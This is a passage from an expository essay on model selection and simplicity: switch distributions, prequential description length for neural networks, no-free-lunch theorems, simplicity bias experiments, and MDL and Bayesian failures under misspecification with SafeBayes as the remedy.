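Van Erven and colleagues found a way to count the early predictions without letting a slow start decide which model is selected. In their example, a simple model predicts each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* from the one before it, and a complex model uses the two before it. The complex model has many more probabilities to learn, so after about 100,000 characters it is 40,000 bits behind. From then on it predicts better, but its total doesn't catch up until about 310,000 characters.

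For the 210,000 characters in between, the simple model still has the shorter description length even though the complex one is now predicting better. Standard Bayesian averaging of the two models doesn't help, because the simple model's large lead gives it nearly all the weight. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon and use it to explain why BIC and related methods sometimes predict worse than AIC.

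The remedy is to predict with the simple model at first and then switch. Since we don't know the best moment to switch, the switch distribution averages over all of them. Grünwald and Roos give a version for two models:

P(x1, …, xn) = sum over i of π(i) × P_simple(x1, …, xi−1) × P_complex(xi, …, xn | x1, …, xi−1)

Here π(i) is the prior probability of switching at observation i, for example 1/(i(i + 1)). The complex model learns from the early data, but they don't count towards its score.

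By the same reasoning as for Solomonoff's mixture, knowing the best moment i to switch in advance would reduce the switch distribution's total loss by at most log2(i(i + 1)) bits. For a switch at 100,000 characters, that is about 33 bits, far less than the 40,000 bits saved.

With only 100 tosses, switching models doesn't shorten the description. Starting with the fair-coin model and changing to the unknown-bias model at toss 51 would save 1.1 bits compared with using the unknown-bias model throughout, but specifying toss 51 takes 11.4 bits.

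The catch-up phenomenon is hard to reconcile with treating the priors in Bayesian model averaging as real beliefs. If the data came from those priors, the probability that any other method would predict them better by 40,000 bits is at most 2^−40,000. Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that this just shows the models were bad and should be replaced with better ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that we should use better models if we have them, but reply that people work with wrong models all the time and may as well get the best predictions out of them.

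I find no answer to that reply in the Bayesian objection as they report it, but accepting the reply means giving up the idea that one model deserves trust at every sample size.

### Description lengths for neural networks

Description length is hard to calculate for a neural network with millions of weights. Listing the weights can take far more bits than the data, and averaging over a prior on them is intractable. For a long time, the usual substitute was a variational code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes it as a form of two-part code that specifies a probability distribution over the weights instead of exact values. The code's length is the average loss on the data for weights drawn from that distribution, plus a penalty for how far the distribution departs from the prior.

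The variational code is longer than the averaged code unless its distribution matches the true posterior. For large networks, distributions simple enough to compute with are often a poor match. A long variational code may therefore result from a bad approximation rather than a complicated network.

Blier and Ollivier used the chain rule instead in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They trained a network on the first part of the data, added up its losses on the next part, retrained it on everything so far, and repeated this through the rest of the data. A receiver with the images and the same training program can decode each batch of labels and repeat the training, so nobody needs to send the weights. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this code compressed the labels to 4.10 kilobits, about 2 percent of their uncompressed length. The variational code was six times as long.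 The network also classified 99.5 percent of the test digits correctly.

According to *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021), these early figures were for a particular pattern of switching between networks, not for a single class of models. Later work gave estimates for large networks without limiting their capacity. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022), Bornschein, Li and Hutter studied how to train networks in sequence to produce such estimates.

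The sum of losses leaves out the length of the training program. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the network's architecture, starting weights, optimiser and settings as part of the model, and warns that their length matters when we compare very different learning methods. If we ignored that length, someone could hide information about the data in the settings. The omission is especially large for a network already trained on other data, because its starting weights may contain billions of bits.

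Blier and Ollivier also argued informally that the sequential code must "contain" the trained network, since the receiver ends up with it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this precise by proving that the extra loss from learning along the way is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. But the code for the weights comes from the training algorithm, so weights have a short description if the algorithm tends to produce them, whether or not they are simple in any other sense.

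Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use this extra loss to measure how much a network learns from its training data. They define

excess description length = total sequential loss − n × test loss of the final model

where n is the number of training examples. If our coin really has a bias of 0.6, the unknown-bias model's total is 100.1 bits and its final forecast would lose about 97.1 bits on 100 new tosses. The excess is 3 bits, the price of learning the bias. If the coin is fair and the 60 heads were luck, the final forecast would lose 102.8 bits on new tosses, so the excess is −2.7. The model has learned something false.

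Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is non-negative on average if no training step worsens expected performance on new data. They want to use the excess to distinguish training that teaches a language model a new ability from training that brings out one it already had. One of the formula's two terms is a held-out test, which bears on whether description length can replace held-out testing.

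*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar quantity to compare data sets instead of models. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to estimate the description length of a trained network.

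Random noise has low epiplexity because the loss never falls. Very repetitive text also has low epiplexity, because a model has little to learn from it. Unlike the coin's description length, epiplexity can depend on the order of the data. Language models, for instance, learn English better from left to right than in reverse. Finzi and colleagues found that models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to do better on unfamiliar tasks, but they stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

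### What the identity leaves open

The chain rule connects code length only to log loss, which may not be the loss we care about. Suppose there are two possible answers in each case, and one classifier always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51. It is never wrong, but its log loss is 0.97 bits per case. Another classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth. It is wrong 10 percent of the time, but its log loss is only 0.68 bits per case, so it has the shorter description length.

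With other losses, the total can also depend on the order of the data. If we score Laplace's rule by squared error, the sequence heads, heads, tails gives a total of 0.92, while heads, tails, heads gives 0.94. Fong and Holmes prove that, among a broad family of scores for Bayesian models, only log loss always gives the same total regardless of order.

The identity doesn't favour simplicity either, because it holds for every code, even one written after seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case where a prior concentrated on a badly overfitted solution has an excellent marginal likelihood but predicts new data poorly. So both the code and the forecaster have to be fixed before seeing the data.

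Even a properly computed total description length measures only how well a model predicted one observed sequence. It doesn't show how the model will do if conditions change, or where two models that have agreed so far will start to differ. If two programs both print ten zeros and then diverge, each has predicted the first ten digits perfectly, so only the code lengths we assigned them in advance can separate them.

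## Whether the problems people actually face favour simple models

When two programs agree on all the data so far, any preference between them must come from something other than that data. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, seem to show that no such preference is better than any other.

### Every method ties

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose the kind completely determines whether a bowl is tasty, and we have tried six kinds and disliked them all. Someone who favours simple rules predicts that we will dislike the other two as well. A contrarian predicts that we will like both. There are four possibilities:

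| The two untried kinds | Mistakes by the simple rule | Mistakes by the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one mistake, whatever the first six bowls were like. So if we average over every way of labelling the unseen cases, all learning methods are wrong half the time.

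This applies to held-out testing as much as to simplicity. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the model with the worst score on the held-out data.

But the averaging gives every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decides each label. We then can't learn anything about the other two bowls from the six we tried. Rao, Gordon and Spears pointed out in 1995 that learning is impossible in such a universe, so all methods do equally badly there. Equal weights aren't neutral either. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz notes that someone who gives equal weight to all sequences of bits is certain in advance that an endless sequence will follow no computable rule.

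Wolpert replies that people who use a learning method have to show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert instead has to justify weighting all problems equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to think of the universe as drawing learning problems at random.

A weaker theorem holds without the equal weights. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other rule does well. For example, if both untried kinds of oatmeal are tasty, the contrarian succeeds and the simple rule fails. Putnam's diagonal argument is another example.

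### Real data are not random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the problems people work on do not resemble random labellings. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than themselves. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets, counting the bits needed to describe the network as part of the compressed size. They shortened the labels of most of the tabular data sets they tried, and of two standard image collections, far more than would be likely if the labels were random.

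A data set needs very little regularity to pass this test. Suppose it has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, half of each kind, and some rule predicts 60 percent of them correctly. Using the rule to encode the labels saves about 290 bits. If it takes 190 bits to describe the rule, the net saving is 100 bits, and the chance of saving that much with random labels is less than one in 10^29. So we can be practically certain that the labels aren't random, even though the only rule we have predicts them poorly and the true rule might be extremely complicated.

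Goldblum and colleagues have better evidence that one kind of preference works in many fields. They arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted new cases well, even though they were designed for images and the tables have no spatial structure. A bound similar to the Occam bound, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, accounted for most of their accuracy.

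However, people choose which problems to give to learning programs, as Webb pointed out in 1996 in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. A knowledgeable user wouldn't try to make a program learn labels that came from a random number generator. The standard data sets are therefore mostly problems that somebody thought the available methods could solve. That makes success on the next such problem more likely, but it also makes the data sets a biased sample of the world.

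### Choosing from a given list

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning methods without assuming anything about how simple the world is. They point out that a method like cross-validation needs a list of candidates as well as data. The no-free-lunch theorems apply once someone has fixed the list, but we can still answer the question of which method chooses best from whatever list we give it.

If we fit m candidates to half of our n observations and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half, the chosen candidate's expected error rate is at most √((ln m)/n) above that of the best candidate. With 10,000 observations, this is 2.1 percentage points for 100 candidates and 3.7 for a million. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that makes the most mistakes, ends up close to the worst candidate. The proof holds for any source of data, as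 long as the observations all come from it independently.

This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, but it doesn't help us choose which candidates to compare. If all the candidates are bad, cross-validation will reliably pick the best of them, which will still be bad. Sterkenburg accepts that his own argument for simple classes of rules has the same limit.

Someone who fills the list with short rules therefore assumes, like someone who uses Solomonoff's weights, that the rules that work tend to be short in the chosen language. This is a claim about the world, or at least about the problems people face, and it could be false.

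### Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity

Neural networks can fit even random labels, and one popular explanation for why they still predict well is that they are biased toward simple functions. This is hard to test because researchers usually can't change the bias much, so something else about the networks might explain the good predictions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to change a network's bias towards simple functions. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. We can write each function as a string of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 such functions. They measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which gives low scores to strings that repeat earlier patterns. They then set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded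 which functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, but this bias became weaker when they drew the weights from a wider distribution.

Next they trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger preference for simple functions made far fewer mistakes than the other. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

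Even the network with the weaker preference produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. This preference was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. But if the probability of a function with complexity K falls as 2^(−0.9K), functions of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as probable as functions of 20 bits. In the experiment, the network with the weaker preference usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the other network usually learned one simpler than the target.

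Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. Weakening the preference for simplicity made predictions worse, but the effect was smaller when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex.

This is strong evidence that a preference for compressible functions improves predictions when the target is compressible. It can't show how often targets are compressible in practice, because the experimenters chose them. Mingard and colleagues infer from the success of neural networks across the sciences that the networks' preferences must match something deep about nature. That may be right, but Webb's point about who chooses the problems applies here too. Mingard and colleagues were also unable to make the preference much stronger, so they couldn't test whether the usual strength is best.

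The number of parameters is the wrong measure of simplicity here. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network with the best predictions had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Dubova and colleagues show the same effect with polynomials fitted to points from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts well because the usual fitting methods pick a smooth curve from the many that pass through the points. Choosing models by BIC, which penalises each parameter, would have ruled out the large models that predict well.

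### Trees with extra branches

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on other measures of simplicity. Webb studied decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. A widely used program, C4.5, stops adding tests once the tree fits the training data well enough. Webb wrote a second program that adds more branches only where there are no training cases, so the larger tree classifies every training case exactly as the smaller one did.

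In Webb's illustration, each case has two measurements, A and B. C4.5 labels every case with A of at most 5 as positive, based on three positive examples. None of those three has B above 5, and all five examples with B above 5 are negative. So a new case with a low A and a high B resembles the three positive examples in A and the five negative ones in B. Webb's program looks for such regions and relabels them. Over a range of standard data sets, the resulting larger trees were on average more accurate on new cases.

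Webb's result is a direct counterexample to the idea that the smaller of two trees with the same training performance will usually predict better. It is weaker evidence against MDL. In a sequential code like Blier and Ollivier's, the extra branches add only the length of Webb's program to the description, because the receiver can run the program to add the same branches. If the larger trees also have a lower log loss, they give the shorter description of the data. The result therefore counts against measuring simplicity by the size of the tree, as many people in machine learning did at the time.

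Webb also describes experiments by other researchers. In 1994, Murphy and Pazzani found that on several artificial problems, the smallest trees that fitted the data predicted worse than slightly larger ones. But a year later, Murphy reported that a preference for small or large trees worked well when it matched the size of the tree that best described the target. Holte had found in 1993 that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of complex trees on a number of standard tasks, though they never beat them.

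In his 1999 criticism of the preference for simpler hypotheses, Domingos also reviewed experiments like Webb's and concluded that simplicity is not a reliable guide to accuracy in practice. The same reply about how to measure simplicity can be made to that conclusion. Sterkenburg describes the theoretical part of Domingos's criticism as a no-free-lunch argument.

### Simple solutions that stop working

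A preference for simplicity can also do harm when the simple rule fits. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles. Each picture indicated the correct label, but the trained networks relied only on the digit, which was easier to recognise. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to chance, although the vehicles still indicated the correct label.

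Held-out data from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because the digits are just as reliable there. In such cases, simplicity and ordinary testing favour the same bad model, and the problem appears only when conditions change, for example with a new camera or at a different hospital.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. If a very small network appears to solve one of them, even on held-out data, it has probably found a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. The paper therefore proposes using small networks to detect such shortcuts. This is sensible advice for computer vision, but it depends on knowing that the problem is hard. The same advice, applied to planetary orbits in Newton's time, would have led physicists to wrongly distrust his law of gravity.

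In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) looked for the preference for simple or complex functions that works best on each task. They used a program to design the activation function, the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input, which affects how simple the network's functions tend to be. For image classification, the program found almost the same formulas that engineers already use. For some tables, regression problems and data sets with shortcuts, it found formulas that favoured more complex functions and predicted better. This is consistent with the result that image networks do well on tables, because their preference for simplicity is much better there than no preference, even if it isn't always the best one.

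### Where scientists need complex models

Dubova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about science, where prediction is only one of several goals. They distinguish two senses of simplicity, having few components, such as causes or variables, and being compatible with few possible observations. Quantum electrodynamics is simple only in the second sense, because it has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. Description length depends mainly on how precise the predictions are, although stating the components also takes bits.

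Whether the simpler assumption is a good starting point depends on what we already know. If most new drugs don't work, it makes sense to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect. But aspirin is known to affect many processes in the body, so assuming that it has no side effects would be a bad start, even though it is the simpler assumption. The benefit of complex models also varies by problem. They have done little better than simple ones at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out, but they have transformed the prediction of protein structures.

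Leaving out variables can also lead scientists to the wrong explanation. Dubova and colleagues mention a set of LEGO prices in which boxes for older children can appear more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. A model with fewer variables may predict prices adequately and still be misleading about what raises them.

Dubova and colleagues suggest that scientists with plenty of data could start with a complex model and simplify it later. This reverses the usual advice to start with a simple model and add to it when it fails to fit the data. One group of psychologists fitted a machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions people made in an online experiment, then used its predictions to find out what their simpler theories were missing. The final theory can still be simple, and the complex model helps scientists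 choose which simple theory to adopt.

### Whether a good record is evidence

Even if simple models had done better on every problem so far, concluding that they will do better on the next one requires assuming that it will be like the earlier ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that justifying this kind of assumption by its past success is circular.

A record of past success supports simplicity only if we already assume that past problems are a guide to future ones. Suppose a preference for simplicity has beaten some alternative on 90 of 100 problems. Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of 91/102, or 89 percent, of winning on the next. But if we give every sequence of wins and losses the same probability, as Wolpert did with labels, the probability is 50 percent, and it would still be 50 percent after 100 wins out of 100.

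Hume took all inductive reasoning to rest on one principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose reply Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, objects that each inference needs some assumption, but not always the same one. We may trust a network on new photographs because they resemble older ones, and our reasons for thinking they do may have nothing to do with the simplicity of the world. The circular argument for induction then becomes a chain, in which each assumption rests on earlier evidence and further assumptions. Samir Okasha finds this less troubling than relying on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that it is closer to how people justify their conclusions, but point out that the chain has no end.

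Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, adds that the languages and concepts we use to measure simplicity come from earlier learning by scientists, cultures and evolution. If short descriptions in such a language have worked well, this may be because people kept the concepts that made useful rules short. That success would then be evidence for those concepts in the areas where people developed them, not for short descriptions in general.

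Held-out testing also faces Hume's problem, because it assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in hand. Someone who relies on such tests therefore can't dismiss simplicity's track record just because relying on it requires induction. But trusting simplicity on a new kind of problem because it worked for images and tables requires a different assumption, that the new problem resembles those in the ways that matter. The results of Teney and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even between two standard data sets. The track record also covers only problems where someone could check the predictions, so it gives only indirect evidence about the rest.

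## What happened when the methods were compared

In an artificial problem, we know the right answer and can measure how close each selection method comes to it. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues used such a problem in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (1997) to compare a version of MDL with a hold-out test and with a penalty rule derived from Vladimir Vapnik's work. No method was best at every sample size. As the amount of data increased, MDL went from best to worst and then caught up again.

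### A hundred intervals with noisy labels

The inputs were random points between 0 and 1. The true function divided this range into 100 equal intervals and labelled them alternately 0 and 1, and random noise flipped 20 percent of the labels in the sample. A hypothesis of complexity d can switch label at most d times across the range, so the true function has a complexity of about 100. For each d, a program found the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training examples, so the selection methods only had to choose d.

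With m examples, the MDL rule chooses the d that minimises

H(training error) + H(d/m), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

The first term is the number of bits per example needed to specify which labels the hypothesis gets wrong. The second is the number needed to specify where it switches. Vapnik's rule instead minimises

training error + (d/m)(1 + √(1 + training error × m/d)).

The hold-out method fitted the hypotheses to 90 percent of the examples and chose the one with the fewest mistakes on the other 10 percent.

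Kearns and colleagues tried samples of up to 3,000 examples and averaged ten runs at each size. Below about 1,000 examples, MDL had the lowest true error and Vapnik's rule the highest. Between about 1,000 and 2,500, Vapnik's rule was best and MDL was much worse than the other two. Above that, MDL's error fell quickly and all three methods did about equally well. The hold-out method stayed fairly close to the best throughout, but was never the best itself.

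MDL did badly in the middle range because it chose a hypothesis that fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Two neighbouring points in the same interval have different labels if the noise flipped exactly one of them, which happens 32 percent of the time. Fitting all the labels therefore takes about 0.32m + 36 switches, or 676 for 2,000 examples. We can compare the scores of this hypothesis with those of the true function and of a hypothesis that never switches:

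| Examples | Rule | No switches | True function | Fits every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | MDL | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| 500 | Vapnik | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | MDL | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | Vapnik | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | MDL | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 4,000 | Vapnik | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

At 2,000 examples, describing the labels takes 2,017 bits with the true function and 1,846 with the function that fits every label, so the second scores better. At 4,000, the description using the true function is shorter by about 90 bits. The calculation puts the change at about 3,350 examples. In the experiment it came earlier, probably because the best hypothesis with 100 switches also fits a little of the noise, which brings its training error below 20 percent.

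The table also shows why MDL did well with very little data. A hypothesis that fits every label gives a new point the label of a nearby example, so it is wrong a little over 20 percent of the time. With 500 examples, Vapnik's rule had a higher error because it chose only about 40 switches and so missed most of the intervals.

With more noise, MDL kept overfitting up to much larger sample sizes. When the noise flipped 40 percent of the labels, MDL was still fitting every label at 15,000 examples. The same calculation suggests it would stop at about 35,000. But a small amount of noise can help. With 2,500 examples, MDL fits every label if the noise rate is 0.5 percent, but selects the true function if it is 2 percent. Kearns and colleagues predicted this effect from the formula and confirmed it in experiments.

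Kearns and colleagues also tested different penalty weights, but on this problem no fixed multiplier they tried worked at every sample size. When they multiplied MDL's complexity term by 1.25, the rule chose no switches until there were nearly 2,000 examples. At 2,000, the modified scores are 1.15 for fitting every label, 1.08 for the true function and still 1.00 for never switching. Halving Vapnik's penalty helped with small samples but led to a long period of overfitting at larger ones.

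### Two problems that look the same to a penalty rule

Kearns and colleagues also proved that this weakness extends beyond the two rules they tested. They define a penalty rule as any formula that scores a hypothesis using only its training error and its complexity relative to the number of examples, with the score getting worse as either increases. For any sample size, they construct two problems such that every penalty rule does badly on at least one, while a hold-out test does well on both.

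In one problem, the hypotheses are again interval functions and the true label is always 0, so the best hypothesis has no switches. Noise flips some of the labels in the sample. When the noise rate is high, a hypothesis with nearly m/2 switches fits all the labels, but its switches only fit the noise.

The other problem has no noise. The inputs are long strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the first m/2 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. A rule that leaves out any of these bits predicts no better than chance. The correct rule also has complexity m/2 and fits all the labels.

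A penalty rule must give these two perfect fits the same score, although one is right and the other only memorises noise. Kearns and colleagues add an input that every hypothesis gets right to the second problem, so that its simple hypotheses have lower training errors than those in the noisy problem. A rule that does well on the second problem chooses the perfect fit over these simple hypotheses, so it must also choose the perfect fit in the noisy problem, where the simple hypotheses have higher errors, and it therefore overfits the noise. A hold-out test distinguishes the two fits because only the right one predicts new cases.

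Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has limits. They have to adjust the two problems to the sample size, and few real problems go from chance to perfect accuracy when one more bit is included.

The same kind of problem can make a hold-out test fail. Suppose each input has 950 bits, and the label depends on whether some unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^950 possible subsets. With 1,000 examples, almost certainly only the right subset fits all the labels. Naming it takes 950 bits, which is 50 fewer than listing the labels, so MDL would select it. But if we hold out 100 examples, about 2^50 wrong subsets fit the remaining 900, and the one we pick will almost certainly predict the held-out labels no better than chance.

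Kearns and colleagues prove that a hold-out test can do much worse than a rival method only if the test set is too small or the examples withheld from training were crucial. The hold-out test's error is at most the error that any rival would have with the smaller training set, plus a term that shrinks as the test set grows. This bound holds for every individual problem, provided the rival does not choose extremely complex models.

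### How much was the code to blame?

Kearns and colleagues call their rule "MDL-inspired" and say that other codes might have done better. Theirs is a two-part code, so it must specify one hypothesis exactly, which wastes bits here. With 2,000 examples, specifying 100 switches takes 573 bits, even though moving a switch past one or two neighbouring points often barely changes the fit.

An averaged code avoids this waste by adding up the probabilities from all placements. With a 5 percent chance of a switch between neighbouring points and a 20 percent noise rate, it needs roughly 1,750 bits for the 2,000 labels. Learning the two rates from the data adds only about 10 bits. The total is nearly 100 bits less than for the hypothesis that fits every label, so the averaged code would favour about 100 switches, whereas the two-part code selected 676.

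A general reason to expect this is that the averaged code uses the whole sequence of earlier labels, which contains more information about the current interval than the previous label alone. The hypothesis that fits every label only uses how often neighbouring labels differ, so it is equivalent to predicting each label from the one before it.

So the experiment is good evidence against this two-part code but weaker evidence against description length in general. The theorem about penalty rules doesn't apply to the averaged code either, because that code's score depends on more than the training error and the number of switches. However, the averaged code did well in this calculation because its assumptions about the noise were right. The next two comparisons test what happens when such assumptions are wrong.

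### The best classifier loses however much data there is

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a problem where both two-part MDL and Bayesian inference keep choosing badly, even with unlimited data. The candidates are one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones that are all equally inaccurate. The good classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, on both easy and hard examples.

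The bad classifiers' accuracy depends on the example. Suppose that 30 percent of examples are easy, and every bad classifier gets them right. On the other 70 percent, each one guesses independently of the others, so its overall error rate is 35 percent.

With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard, so a given bad classifier has a chance of about 2^−7,000 of guessing them all correctly. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and one among roughly the first 2^7,000 will have made no mistakes. Under the kind of prior Grünwald and Langford consider, naming the k-th classifier takes about log2 k bits, so naming this one takes about 7,000 bits.

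The good classifier takes very few bits to name, but it makes about 2,000 mistakes, and specifying them takes H(0.2) × 10,000, or about 7,200 bits. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier that fit the training data well by chance, and that classifier will be wrong on 35 percent of new examples.

More data don't help. The lucky classifier fails on the next 10,000 examples, but another one, much further down the list, fits all 20,000. With either the good classifier or a lucky one, the description of the data grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it stays shorter with the lucky one. Giving the good classifier a prior probability of 99 percent doesn't help either, because that only adds a fixed number of bits to the descriptions that use the others.

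In general, if the best classifier's error rate is μ, the construction can make MDL and Bayes converge to any error rate between μ and H(μ)/2. The upper limit is 36 percent for μ = 20 percent and 4 percent for μ = 1 percent, so in the second case the error rate can be four times the best classifier's. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the Bayesian classifier's average error rate can't stay above H(μ), which is 8 percent for μ = 1 percent.

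The preference for simplicity isn't enough to cause the failure. Grünwald and Langford prove that a different rule finds the best classifier, even with the same prior P. This rule minimises a version of the Occam bound that allows for mistakes:

training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln m)/(2m)).

With 10,000 examples and a prior probability of one half, the good classifier scores 0.22. The lucky classifier has no training errors but scores 0.49 because its name is long. MDL gives equal weight to the bits used to name a classifier and the bits used to correct its mistakes. The Occam bound weights them differently because it is designed to limit the error rate on new cases.

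A hold-out test would also work if we limited the candidates. We could take the first classifier on the list, the best-fitting of the first ten, the best-fitting of the first hundred and so on, and test each on new examples. The good classifier is first on the list, so it would be one of the candidates, and its 20 percent error rate would stand out. But if we tested the whole infinite list on the held-out data, some bad classifier would again pass by luck.

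The construction depends on a false assumption that Grünwald and Langford make to turn classifiers into probability distributions, which is that each classifier's chance of being wrong is the same for every input. In their problem, the input includes the answers of all the classifiers. If the bad classifiers all agree, the example is almost certainly easy and their answer is right, so a good classifier that disagrees with them is almost certainly wrong. Its mistakes are therefore partly predictable from the input, and the assumption is false even for the best classifier. If the assumption were true of the best classifier, a well-known theorem would guarantee that Bayesian inference eventually finds it. The failure also requires a set of classifiers with infinite VC dimension. A prior that falls faster along the list reduces the possible damage. If naming the k-th classifier took 2 log2 k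 bits, the upper limit would be H(μ)/4, which is about 18 percent for μ = 20 percent but 2 percent, or twice μ, for μ = 1 percent.

A Bayesian could object that Bayes' rule was never meant for models that are all false. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it for such models all the time, because they rarely know how the noise in a classification problem arises. They concede that their way of turning classifiers into probability distributions is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, than for the yes-or-no classifiers in their proof. The example is also very artificial, since real lists of classifiers rarely contain endless independent guessers.

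### Easy data points that make predictions worse

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. Their data had up to 100 possible explanatory variables, but the outcome depended on only the first four. The candidate models used the first p variables, for every p from 0 to the maximum, with standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance.

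When the models' assumptions were true, Bayesian averaging worked very well. It found the four relevant variables, and the many irrelevant candidates did no harm.

Then Grünwald and van Ommen replaced about half of the data with points at which every variable and the outcome were zero. These points lie exactly on the true regression line, but they break the assumption that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The researchers also doubled the variance at the other points, which kept the overall variance the same.

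In 30 runs with a maximum of 50 variables, the Bayesian method favoured models with far too many variables. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best model, and it also underestimated its errors. The method eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they haven't proved this.

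In a version with polynomials, removing the easy points was enough to make the method do well, so including those points had made its predictions worse even though the data were correct.

### Good log loss from bad hypotheses

Averaging can hide the faults of the hypotheses it combines. Suppose a coin is fair, but our only hypotheses are that heads has probability 0.2 or 0.8. Each hypothesis loses 1.32 bits per toss on average. An equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses only 1 bit. The mixture predicts better than either hypothesis because it behaves like a third hypothesis that isn't in the model.

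In the regression problem, the mixture contains many overfitted models that all predict an outcome near zero for the easy points, with very little uncertainty. This gives an excellent log loss on half the data, which outweighs the loss from their poor predictions on the other points. After about 90 observations, the mixture's total log loss was more than 40 bits below that of the best single hypothesis in any of the models. If the model and prior were right, such a large advantage would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression".

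This is a problem for the argument that a short description length means good prediction. The argument is correct for log loss, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants a low log loss. But people usually fit regressions to estimate an average effect or to predict with small squared error. In a linear model with a fixed noise variance, a single hypothesis with a lower expected log loss also has a lower expected squared error. This isn't true of a mixture of hypotheses, which can compress the data very well and still give bad estimates.

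### Testing how much to trust the data

Their remedy, SafeBayes, makes Bayesian updating more cautious. Standard updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives the data. SafeBayes first raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate. With η = 1, this is standard updating, and with η = 0, the data have no effect. With η = 0.5, the data count half as much, so the prior's preference for small coefficients and few variables has more influence.

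SafeBayes chooses the learning rate η by prequential scoring. It tries a range of values and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. It measures loss as the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the updated distribution, so a mixture of bad hypotheses no longer gets credit for predictions that none of them would make.

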